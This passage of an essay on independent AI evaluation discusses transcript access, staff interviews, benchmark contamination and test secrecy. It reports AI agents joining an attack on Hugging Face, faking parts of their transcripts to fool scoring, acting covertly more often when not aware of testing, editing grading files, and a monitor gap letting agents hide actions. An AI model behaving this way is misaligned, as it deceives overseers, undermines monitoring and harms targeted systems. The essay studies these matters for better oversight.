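The investigators noticed that transcripts were missing by comparing them with the message board. Any message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts they had for the agents who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. Because 15 messages is a small sample, OpenAI then checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

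METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, before the second visit. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much longer, and chose to continue with the existing data on the understanding that the report would describe the data's limits. After the checks showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited the investigators back.

OpenAI had selected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. The new search looked for any transcript from the test that mentioned the message board, so it depended much less on OpenAI's judgment of what was important. The investigators repeated their check on the enlarged set. For 93 of 100 messages, they found exactly where an agent had written them, and they believed they had found the source of six more. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

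On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had faked small parts of their own transcripts, in about 7 per cent of those examined, to see whether they could fool the test's scoring system. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. A report published after the second visit would have included neither discovery. Some of the improvement may have come from two more days of work rather than from the new transcripts, but this is still the clearest case in which evaluators with limited material missed something important.

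The investigators also needed some luck to discover how much was missing. They had an independent record, the message board, to check the transcripts against, and the company was willing to help when the check failed. The evaluator in the first section's invented case had a sample of transcripts and nothing to compare it with.

### What stayed out of reach

The investigators could not query the research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They could read what it had done, but could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to see why it had joined the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If so, the investigators could not have queried the model even with the same access as OpenAI's researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves,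 and had to request each dataset.

The day before the agreement, METR had published a post on how outsiders could investigate incidents of this kind, including the questions they should answer. The agreement covered much of what the post described, but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigation covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had reported that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards.

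### Too much to read

Each new batch of data made the investigators more dependent on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to run them. METR says the work would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available.

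These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the main findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous label, the agent describing this didn't make clear that it was deceptive.

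Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, as about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that the method would be "laughably unacceptable" if models really were conspiring with each other. Another commenter agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more information. The first criticism seems right, though incomplete. An investigation into whether a model can be trusted shouldn't depend so heavily on that model. Evaluators could at least have another company's model repeat part of the reading, if the developer agreed to share its transcripts with that company.

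Another partial remedy, suggested by Anthropic's sabotage game, is for people to read the most suspicious transcripts themselves instead of relying on an overall summary. This would have been harder at OpenAI, where investigators had trouble understanding short extracts without a lot of context. Access to more records therefore helps much less if evaluators do not also get the time and staff to read them.

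### White-box access and its risks

The best argument for white-box access is that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly against instructions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot run this experiment and might mistake the lower rate for the model's normal behaviour.

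Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, while its activations showed unspoken signs that it was aware of being tested in 6.5 per cent. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to the activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. If a developer uses steering to make its model less aware of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

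These figures are good evidence that evaluators who see only outputs can misjudge a model. They do not show how many more faults evaluators would find with white-box access, and the sandbagging game shows that signals inside a model can be misleading too. Apollo also carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in getting this access.

The main objection is security, and it goes beyond the theft of weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a dishonest evaluator could use a model with weakened safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator would learn how to get around the developer's safety filters, and that knowledge would be valuable to attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens, but these take up staff time at the developer. Some of the more ambitious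 technical solutions are not yet practical on a large scale. Apollo believes that white-box access is compatible with security, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the details.

The objection is a good reason to control white-box access carefully, but not to refuse it altogether, and it is stronger against some kinds of access than others. In the sandbagging game, the most useful extra permission was to train the models on a few examples, which a developer could allow through a restricted interface while keeping the weights on its own machines. At OpenAI, the investigators most needed a complete set of transcripts, which they could read on the premises without access to the weights.

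## Should the company be present when evaluators talk to its staff?

Evaluators often need staff to explain the records they receive, and staff may speak differently when their employer is listening. It seems reasonable for a company to accompany evaluators while they work with sensitive systems, but interviews with ordinary employees should usually be private. Most of the evidence for this comes from other fields, because AI companies have only just begun to host evaluators.

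Charnock and colleagues list interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels as ways for evaluators to learn from staff. The engineer in the invented case, who repaired the tasks after noticing a model editing the tests that graded its code, could in principle have used any of these to tell an evaluator what happened. How much the engineer would have said depends partly on who else was present.

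### Interviews with a company observer

Suppose the evaluator interviews the engineer, and the developer sends a manager to sit in. The evaluator asks whether anything unusual happened halfway through the training run. The engineer says that some tasks had faulty graders and that the team fixed them. The manager adds that such faults are common and offers to send the repair log. Within a few minutes, the evaluator has learned something true and gained useful context. But the engineer may have left out that the model seemed to be looking for these faults, or that a colleague wanted to stop the run and a manager refused.

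The developer hears every question, so it knows that the evaluator is interested in the middle of the run. It can prepare the next person on the schedule, who may then arrive with the right documents, or with the same account as the engineer. The manager can interrupt, so the engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret by accident. But any criticism from the engineer reaches someone who may influence their pay or promotion.

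Some AI companies have considered observing evaluators outside interviews as well. In October 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report on talks between evaluators and Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had promised to embed them. One person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked. The companies feared that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. However, an observer who is there all day sees which transcripts the evaluators reread and who stops at their desks, so the company could learn what the evaluators suspect before they have decided whether to raise it.

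Charnock and colleagues also mention supervision as a way to protect trade secrets, but they list alternatives. Developers can keep evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, vet them in advance and limit what they take off site. These measures protect secrets without the developer learning what staff have said, so developers should probably try them first.

Evaluators can find serious faults even with an escort. OpenAI had someone accompany the METR and Redwood Research staff who tested its monitoring system in the summer of 2026. CNA reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might be able to get around its security limits and do anything its user was allowed to do. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its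 production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

This is good evidence that supervised technical work can succeed, but it is little evidence about interviews. An evaluator can demonstrate a gap in a monitor whether or not an escort is watching. But if the fault is that a manager ignored a warning, the evaluator may need someone to admit it.

### Interviews with approved staff

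Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses a list of approved employees. OpenAI chooses who is on it, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee not on the list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The evaluators also have no access to Slack, so they cannot search internal messages for other people worth adding to the list.

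A list of staff can help evaluators get good answers to the questions they already have. OpenAI says that evaluators' access includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, who are sensible people to ask. But whoever writes the list needs to know who holds the relevant evidence. In the invented case, the managers may never have heard about the engineer's repair, so even an honest list could leave the engineer out. The evaluator could not tell whether the omission was deliberate.

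The developer learns less than it would from sitting in on every interview, but it still learns a lot. For example, if Apollo asks to add the person who maintains the graders for programming tasks, OpenAI can guess what Apollo is looking into.

Permission to talk protects employees on the list, although they can still get into trouble over what they say. Employees who are not on the list are in a much worse position. Anyone among them who wants to report a manager's decision will know that OpenAI must be told that someone has approached the evaluators before the conversation can properly begin. Few are likely to try if OpenAI also learns their names.

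Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some evaluators speak to and has set different terms for each evaluation group. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on the magazine's motives. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale made a similar point by asking people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers".

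There is a reasonable case for the list of default interviewees in a first pilot. Apollo's small team has a narrow task and might struggle to handle complaints from across a large company. A list also makes staff less likely to reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment. But these reasons are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI must know when anyone else contacts Apollo, since Apollo could decline to discuss anything outside its scope.

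### Attestation

Evaluators who hear something important in an interview may not be free to publish it. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes attestation among its protocols for embedded assessments, so the practice may extend beyond Apollo.

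Suppose the engineer tells Apollo about the edited tests. If Apollo finds the 400 transcripts, it can report the behaviour without an attestation, though OpenAI may still redact confidential evidence. If Apollo can't find them, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI confirms it, readers get a formal admission from the company, which is worth more than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declines, readers might learn only that it would not confirm a statement about training, which would tell them very little unless Apollo could describe what the statement was about.

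Attestation is useful because employees can be wrong, repeat gossip or know only part of a story, and it would be unfair to publish their remarks as established facts. But when evaluators ask the company to attest to a remark, the company learns what somebody said. If the remark is about graders and only two of the ten people on the approved list worked on them, the company can probably guess who made it.

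Evaluators can reduce this risk by looking for a written record first, and by requesting enough material that the request doesn't point to one person. This is harder when they have few records. In December, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will have less material to confirm what staff tell it with, and will depend more on OpenAI's attestations.

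The right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. But a developer with something serious to hide might still prefer a vague note about a missing attestation to a clear account of the fault.

### Private conversations that any employee may start

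With an open private channel, the engineer could hear that evaluators are in the building, write to them and meet them alone. The evaluators might then learn on the first day about the repair and the team chat in which the engineer mentioned it. The main advantage of letting staff initiate contact is that they can point to faults that evaluators have not thought to look for.

Without a manager in the room, the evaluator also loses some context. Nobody points out, for example, that faulty graders are common, and an employee with a grudge can tell a one-sided story. The evaluator can deal with much of this by checking the records and later asking the company for an explanation in a shared session, without saying where the question came from.

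If the company is absent, it learns nothing about the discussion until the evaluator raises the subject, so it has less chance to prepare its staff or conceal evidence. A real drawback is that the company also can't tell whether an employee has revealed a trade secret, and even careful employees cannot always avoid doing so. One person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

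An employee who speaks privately to evaluators could be fired or face a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement if the company finds out. These conversations are not very private if the company can read the messages on an evaluator's laptop or use door records to see who attended a meeting. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood's researchers used devices issued by OpenAI.

When staff can't speak confidentially, outsiders have trouble interpreting their silence. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share relevant information with the investigators confidentially. The employees may have had nothing important to add, but outsiders couldn't tell that from the investigation's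 conclusion.

### The October dismissals

The risk to employees became the subject of a public dispute on 8 October 2026, when three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership about their dismissal the week before. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

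OpenAI replied the next day in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter mentioned. OpenAI said it does not dismiss staff for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It gave no details of the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

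The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company did not tell him which communications it meant and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

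Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

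The public evidence does not settle which account is right, but other employees have reason to be cautious either way. If OpenAI's account is right, sensitive information was mishandled, but the company has not said publicly how. If the researchers' account is right, an employee could lose their job for doing assigned work with an evaluator or for criticising the company. Wang warned those still there: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The evidence that colleagues have become less candid comes mainly from the three researchers, and anyone outside OpenAI would find such a change hard to measure.

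### Workplace and nuclear inspections

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, representatives of the employer and of the employees may accompany an inspector around the workplace, but the inspector may also question employers and employees privately. A factory's manager can therefore explain how a machine works, and the person who operates it can later tell the inspector in private that its guard has been broken for a month.

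The Act supports this privacy in other ways. It forbids employers from punishing employees who complain or testify, and employees who think they have been punished for this have 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor. It also makes it a crime to give a company unauthorised advance notice of an inspection. Embedded evaluators have none of these legal protections. Their access depends on a contract, and a developer that dislikes their methods can decline to invite them back.

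The rule for nuclear safeguards inspectors is more favourable to the party they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the state's representatives accompany inspectors, provided that they do not delay or impede the work. This makes sense for much of the inspectors' work. They count and measure material, compare the results with the accounts, and check seals and cameras, and an escort's presence does not change the measurements.

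AI evaluations involve both kinds of evidence. An escort does less harm when evaluators test a monitor or search transcripts, which is similar to the nuclear inspectors' work. When evaluators ask why a team ignored an alert, they are more like the workplace inspectors, because the answer depends on a person who has something to lose. A developer could reasonably cite the nuclear rule to justify escorts in a server room, but the rule is a poor precedent for sitting in on interviews.

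### How much an observer changes

Nobody appears to have compared what AI company staff say with and without their employer present, but research on surveys offers some indirect evidence. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed studies of how people answer when someone else is in the room. People tended to report sensitive behaviour less often when a parent was present, whereas a spouse's presence made no clear difference overall. This may be because a parent is more likely to learn something new and punish it. If so, a manager might have a similar effect on an employee, but a colleague who already knows the facts might have very little effect.

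Weapons inspections in Iraq show that a right to private interviews isn't always enough. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi officials without government observers. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspection commission, told the Council that the roughly 11 people his team had invited would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at a government office. He suggested that they may have wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A private meeting was itself dangerous for them, and their reluctance was poor evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, because investigators later found that it had no stockpiles of them.

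Evaluators could make private meetings safer for staff by interviewing everyone on a team for roughly the same time. The company would then know who had met the evaluators but not who had raised a problem. This takes more staff time, though probably not much in a team of ten or twenty. Afterwards, the evaluators could raise any disputed points with managers in a shared session, where the managers could supply missing context.

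The company should still be present in some cases. An executive explaining official policy speaks for the company, so there is little reason to exclude its lawyer. The company could also ask to attend a technical briefing on a valuable secret, such as an unreleased training method, as long as the staff who give it can meet the evaluators alone afterwards.

Staff would also need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator. The evaluators' public letter of September, which had more than 200 signatories by October, calls for protection from retaliation. That protection has to cover employees as well as evaluators if it is to help staff speak candidly. A body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone over their dealings with an evaluator. The committee could see confidential details the company won't publish, and it could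 tell staff whether the dismissal was for a breach they could have avoided.

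## What should evaluators keep from developers?

Evaluators should withhold their test questions and answers, and sometimes the timing of a check, but they should generally tell the developer about any fault they find. Secrecy also means that fewer people can notice when a question is wrong. In 2026 a largely secret mathematics test turned out to have errors in 42 per cent of its problems.

### How training spoils a test

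If a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems that were not in its training data, it will probably solve a similar share of other problems like them. If it trained on those problems and their solutions, it may have memorized some of the answers, so its score is a much weaker predictor of how it will do on new problems.

This contamination can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects whose code many developers use as training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its ID.

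Remembering a solution is especially helpful when a test is badly made. One task's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original fix could pass where a good programmer would probably fail. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It first suspected contamination when another of its models, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible.

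Developers can also train for a test without seeing its hidden questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the colours ARC-AGI uses, even though its prompt contained only numbers. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI data, but not that Google meant to raise its score.

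### Hidden questions and private scoring

With held-out tests, the evaluator usually runs the model and marks its answers. However, if a model runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets of tasks. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set and requires their providers to agree not to retain any data. It uses the fully private set for its competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks in each hidden set of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, has 25 public games and 55 in each hidden set.

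These agreements depend on the developer keeping its word, unless cryptographic or hardware methods can replace them. They can also prevent a test. In June 2026, Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. That was probably the right decision, since a leak could have spoiled the questions for every later model, but it left the public without a verified score for one of the strongest models available.

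Hidden questions are less useful if they closely resemble the public ones. The foundation made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public games, but a developer can still train for the general format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after that format became public, and the model did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by another author. This is a reason to check a large gain against a test that the developer had no chance to prepare for, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the hidden games.

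### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch did not say so when it announced the test in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission. Epoch disclosed the funding around the time OpenAI announced a record score for o3 that December. The full terms came out only in January 2025, after a public row that Fortune covered in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

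Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising that set, so it could not yet have used the complete set to check o3's record. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

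OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and it said the data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. The short time between the test's creation and o3's announcement makes this more plausible. But outsiders could not confirm it, and a promise not to train on the problems does not rule out other uses. For example, a developer could see that its model fails at algebraic geometry and buy more training data on that subject, or try several versions of a model on the problems and release the best.

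The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the holdout was not hidden, because OpenAI would own its questions and see them in advance. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His criticism is fair, because withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them, but a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to work them out.

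Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements proactively. It also contacted existing contributors individually. These changes improved disclosure much more than they changed access. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which Epoch published in 2026, states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can now allow for this when they compare OpenAI's scores with those of its rivals, but they still can't tell how much difference it makes.

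### What 50 hidden questions can detect

Suppose a developer has seen 300 of a test's questions and the evaluator has kept another 50 hidden. The model solves 180 of the 300 (60 per cent) and 22 of the 50 (44 per cent). To judge whether the 16-point gap could be luck, the evaluator can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce. The result is called a z-score.

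The model solved 202 of the 350 questions overall, or 57.7 per cent. If it were equally good at both groups, the standard error would be:

√(0.577 × 0.423 × (1/300 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points

The z-score is therefore 16 / 7.5, or about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly treat a z-score above 1.96 as significant, so the result is only just significant. If the model had solved one more hidden question, the z-score would have been 1.9.

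With a hidden set of this size, the evaluator can therefore detect contamination only if it has a large effect on the score. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for the evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. If training on the questions had raised the score by 5 points, the evaluator would usually miss it. Hiding 300 questions instead of 50 would help, but the observed gap would still have to be about 8 points to be significant.

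A significant gap doesn't prove contamination either, because the hidden questions may just be harder. The evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing the hidden questions at random and by testing models from developers that have seen neither group of questions. If those models' scores also drop by 16 points, harder questions are the likely cause.

ARC Prize makes a similar comparison before it accepts a new score. For ARC-AGI-2, the public and semi-private scores must be within 3 points of each other. That is strict for a test of this size, since a score near 50 per cent on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and an honest entry could easily fail by chance. For ARC-AGI-3, the limit is 15 points. Difficulty is hard to judge on that test, even for the foundation. In April 2026 it described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but in its later testing policy it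 described them as harder than the semi-private set.

### Unannounced checks

A developer that knows when a check will happen can prepare for it even if it has never seen the questions. It might tighten its filters that week or brief its staff. Evaluators can make this harder by testing a public model through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. ARC Prize partly follows this approach by testing public models through the commercial services that customers use, but it works closely with the providers, who know that it tests new models.

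An evaluator who tests a model as a customer sees what users receive, which may differ from what the model can do. Anthropic's filters screened each prompt sent to Fable 5 and, in the company's own apps, passed flagged ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. One of those apps, Claude Code, noted the switch only in a separate log. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged ones, and 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. An evaluator who wants to know what the model itself can do will usually need the developer's help, and so can't test unannounced.

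Evaluators inside a company could also wait until a week was over before choosing to read its transcripts. In the invented case, this would stop the developer from supplying a sample from only the last weeks of the run. They could also slip a harmless imitation of an attack into the developer's systems to see whether the monitors raise an alarm. One or two senior people would need to know, so that the company didn't shut down a real system in response. Such checks seem to be rare in AI so far.

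### Errors in secret tests

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Expert mathematicians had already reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI had previously estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors.

The final count was higher still. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent. Earlier scores had therefore relied on an answer key with many mistakes, and some models had probably lost marks for correct answers.

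Secrecy is probably one reason these errors lasted. Epoch had made only 12 problems public, so outside mathematicians could not check the rest. But the problems are so hard that a typical one takes a specialist several hours, and few people would have checked hundreds of them without being paid. Even the experts who did see the problems missed most of the errors.

The programming test SWE-bench Pro shows that public questions can be just as bad. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and later audited its 731 public tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731) to be broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. OpenAI settled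 on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. Models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of tasks were broken, any model scoring above 70 per cent must have passed some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

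Openness did allow an independent check. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone describes auditing the whole set alone and finding 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable. They reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply. Publishing a test makes its errors easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone corrects them.

### Releasing some questions and replacing the rest

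A common compromise is to publish a sample of the questions, hide the rest, and replace the hidden ones regularly. Even a small sample can reveal a high error rate. If Epoch had picked its 12 public problems at random, an error rate of 42 per cent would have meant about five bad problems among them, compared with fewer than one under the earlier estimate. Mathematicians who checked all 12 carefully could have seen that something was badly wrong, but they could not have corrected the hidden problems.

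A public sample of test questions is a fair guide to the quality of the hidden questions only if it resembles them. But the closer the resemblance, the more a developer gains by training on questions like those in the sample. ARC Prize chose to protect the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders can learn little about them from the public games.

Replacing questions helps with both problems. The evaluator can publish retired questions with their answers, so anyone can check whether past scores were fair. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year, partly because the semi-private tasks become more exposed with use. Making new questions is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and had ten people try each game. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless the evaluator runs some old models on the new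 set.

For tests of ordinary skills, this compromise seems better than permanent secrecy or full publication. It suits tests of dangerous knowledge less well, because even a retired question could help someone build a weapon, and governments keep some of those tests classified. For those tests, evaluators could instead pay outside experts to review the questions under a confidentiality agreement. AI models can now do some of this review, as they did for Epoch and OpenAI, but an evaluator who sends secret questions to a company's model may be showing them to the developer it wants to test.

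Some tests need no secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, so there are no solutions to leak. Software checks any proof that a model produces, although people can still make mistakes when translating a problem into the software's language. The method works only where a computer can verify the answer, which rules out most questions about whether a model is honest or safe.

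### Findings that return to training

Evaluators want developers to fix the faults they report, but a developer can spoil a test by training on its results. In the invented case, the model altered a grading file in 3 of the evaluator's 500 hidden tasks. Suppose the evaluator hands over those three tasks and the developer trains the model until it handles them properly. If the evaluator then reruns all 500, the model may get a perfect score because it no longer alters grading files, or because it has learned not to on those three tasks.

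The evaluator should therefore describe the fault fully and give a few examples, but hold back other tasks for a second test. If that test used 500 new tasks and the model still altered files at the old rate of 0.6 per cent, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Withholding the fault itself would be hard to justify, since people might be using the model in the meantime.

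A developer can learn too much even from total scores if it receives them often. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, to a hidden test of 50 questions. If luck affects each version independently, the highest score will average about 63 per cent. A developer that keeps that version and reports its score has gained about 13 points from luck, without seeing any of the questions. ARC Prize tells companies not to treat its tests as a development tool, and evaluators in general would do well to limit the number of attempts.

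The same problem affects the evidence that developers use to monitor their models. A model's written reasoning sometimes contains plans to cheat. Research suggests that a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning can learn to leave out the incriminating parts while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI says it does not show a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score its work during training. OpenAI's staff and monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as it doesn't affect the reward.

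Developers do not always follow their stated practices. OpenAI has disclosed that graders could see some recent models' reasoning during part of training, which it discovered after building a system to look for such cases. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Outside evaluators could check for this mistake if they saw what each grader received, which requires access to the training code and records but not to the weights.

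OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also measures, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This could show that a model is becoming harder to monitor. But if OpenAI repeatedly adjusted its training until the measurement improved, it would need separate cases that it had not used in that process to check whether the model had really become easier to monitor.

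## When does dividing information sharpen judgement, and when does it hide faults?

Dividing information tends to help while people are still forming their judgements, but it hides faults if nobody combines the information before a decision. An evaluator who doesn't know what the developer thinks of a transcript can read it with a more open mind. But two evaluators who never discuss what they saw may each dismiss a clue to the same fault. Most of the evidence for this comes from forensic science, social psychology and economic theory, not from AI.

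### Why more information should not hurt

The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard argument against withholding information from decision-makers. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined an experiment as anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Reading a sample of transcripts is an experiment in this sense, because the chance of seeing misbehaviour depends on how the model behaves. A decision problem is a set of possible actions, each with a loss in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can do at least as well as someone using the second.

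Blackwell proved that one result is at least as informative as another whenever someone could imitate the second using only the first and random noise. In the invented case, an evaluator with all two million transcripts could draw 5,000 of them at random, so the full set is at least as informative as the sample. Extra evidence never makes a set less informative, because a person who has it can ignore it. An ideal decision-maker therefore never does worse on average by learning more, although a particular clue can still mislead.

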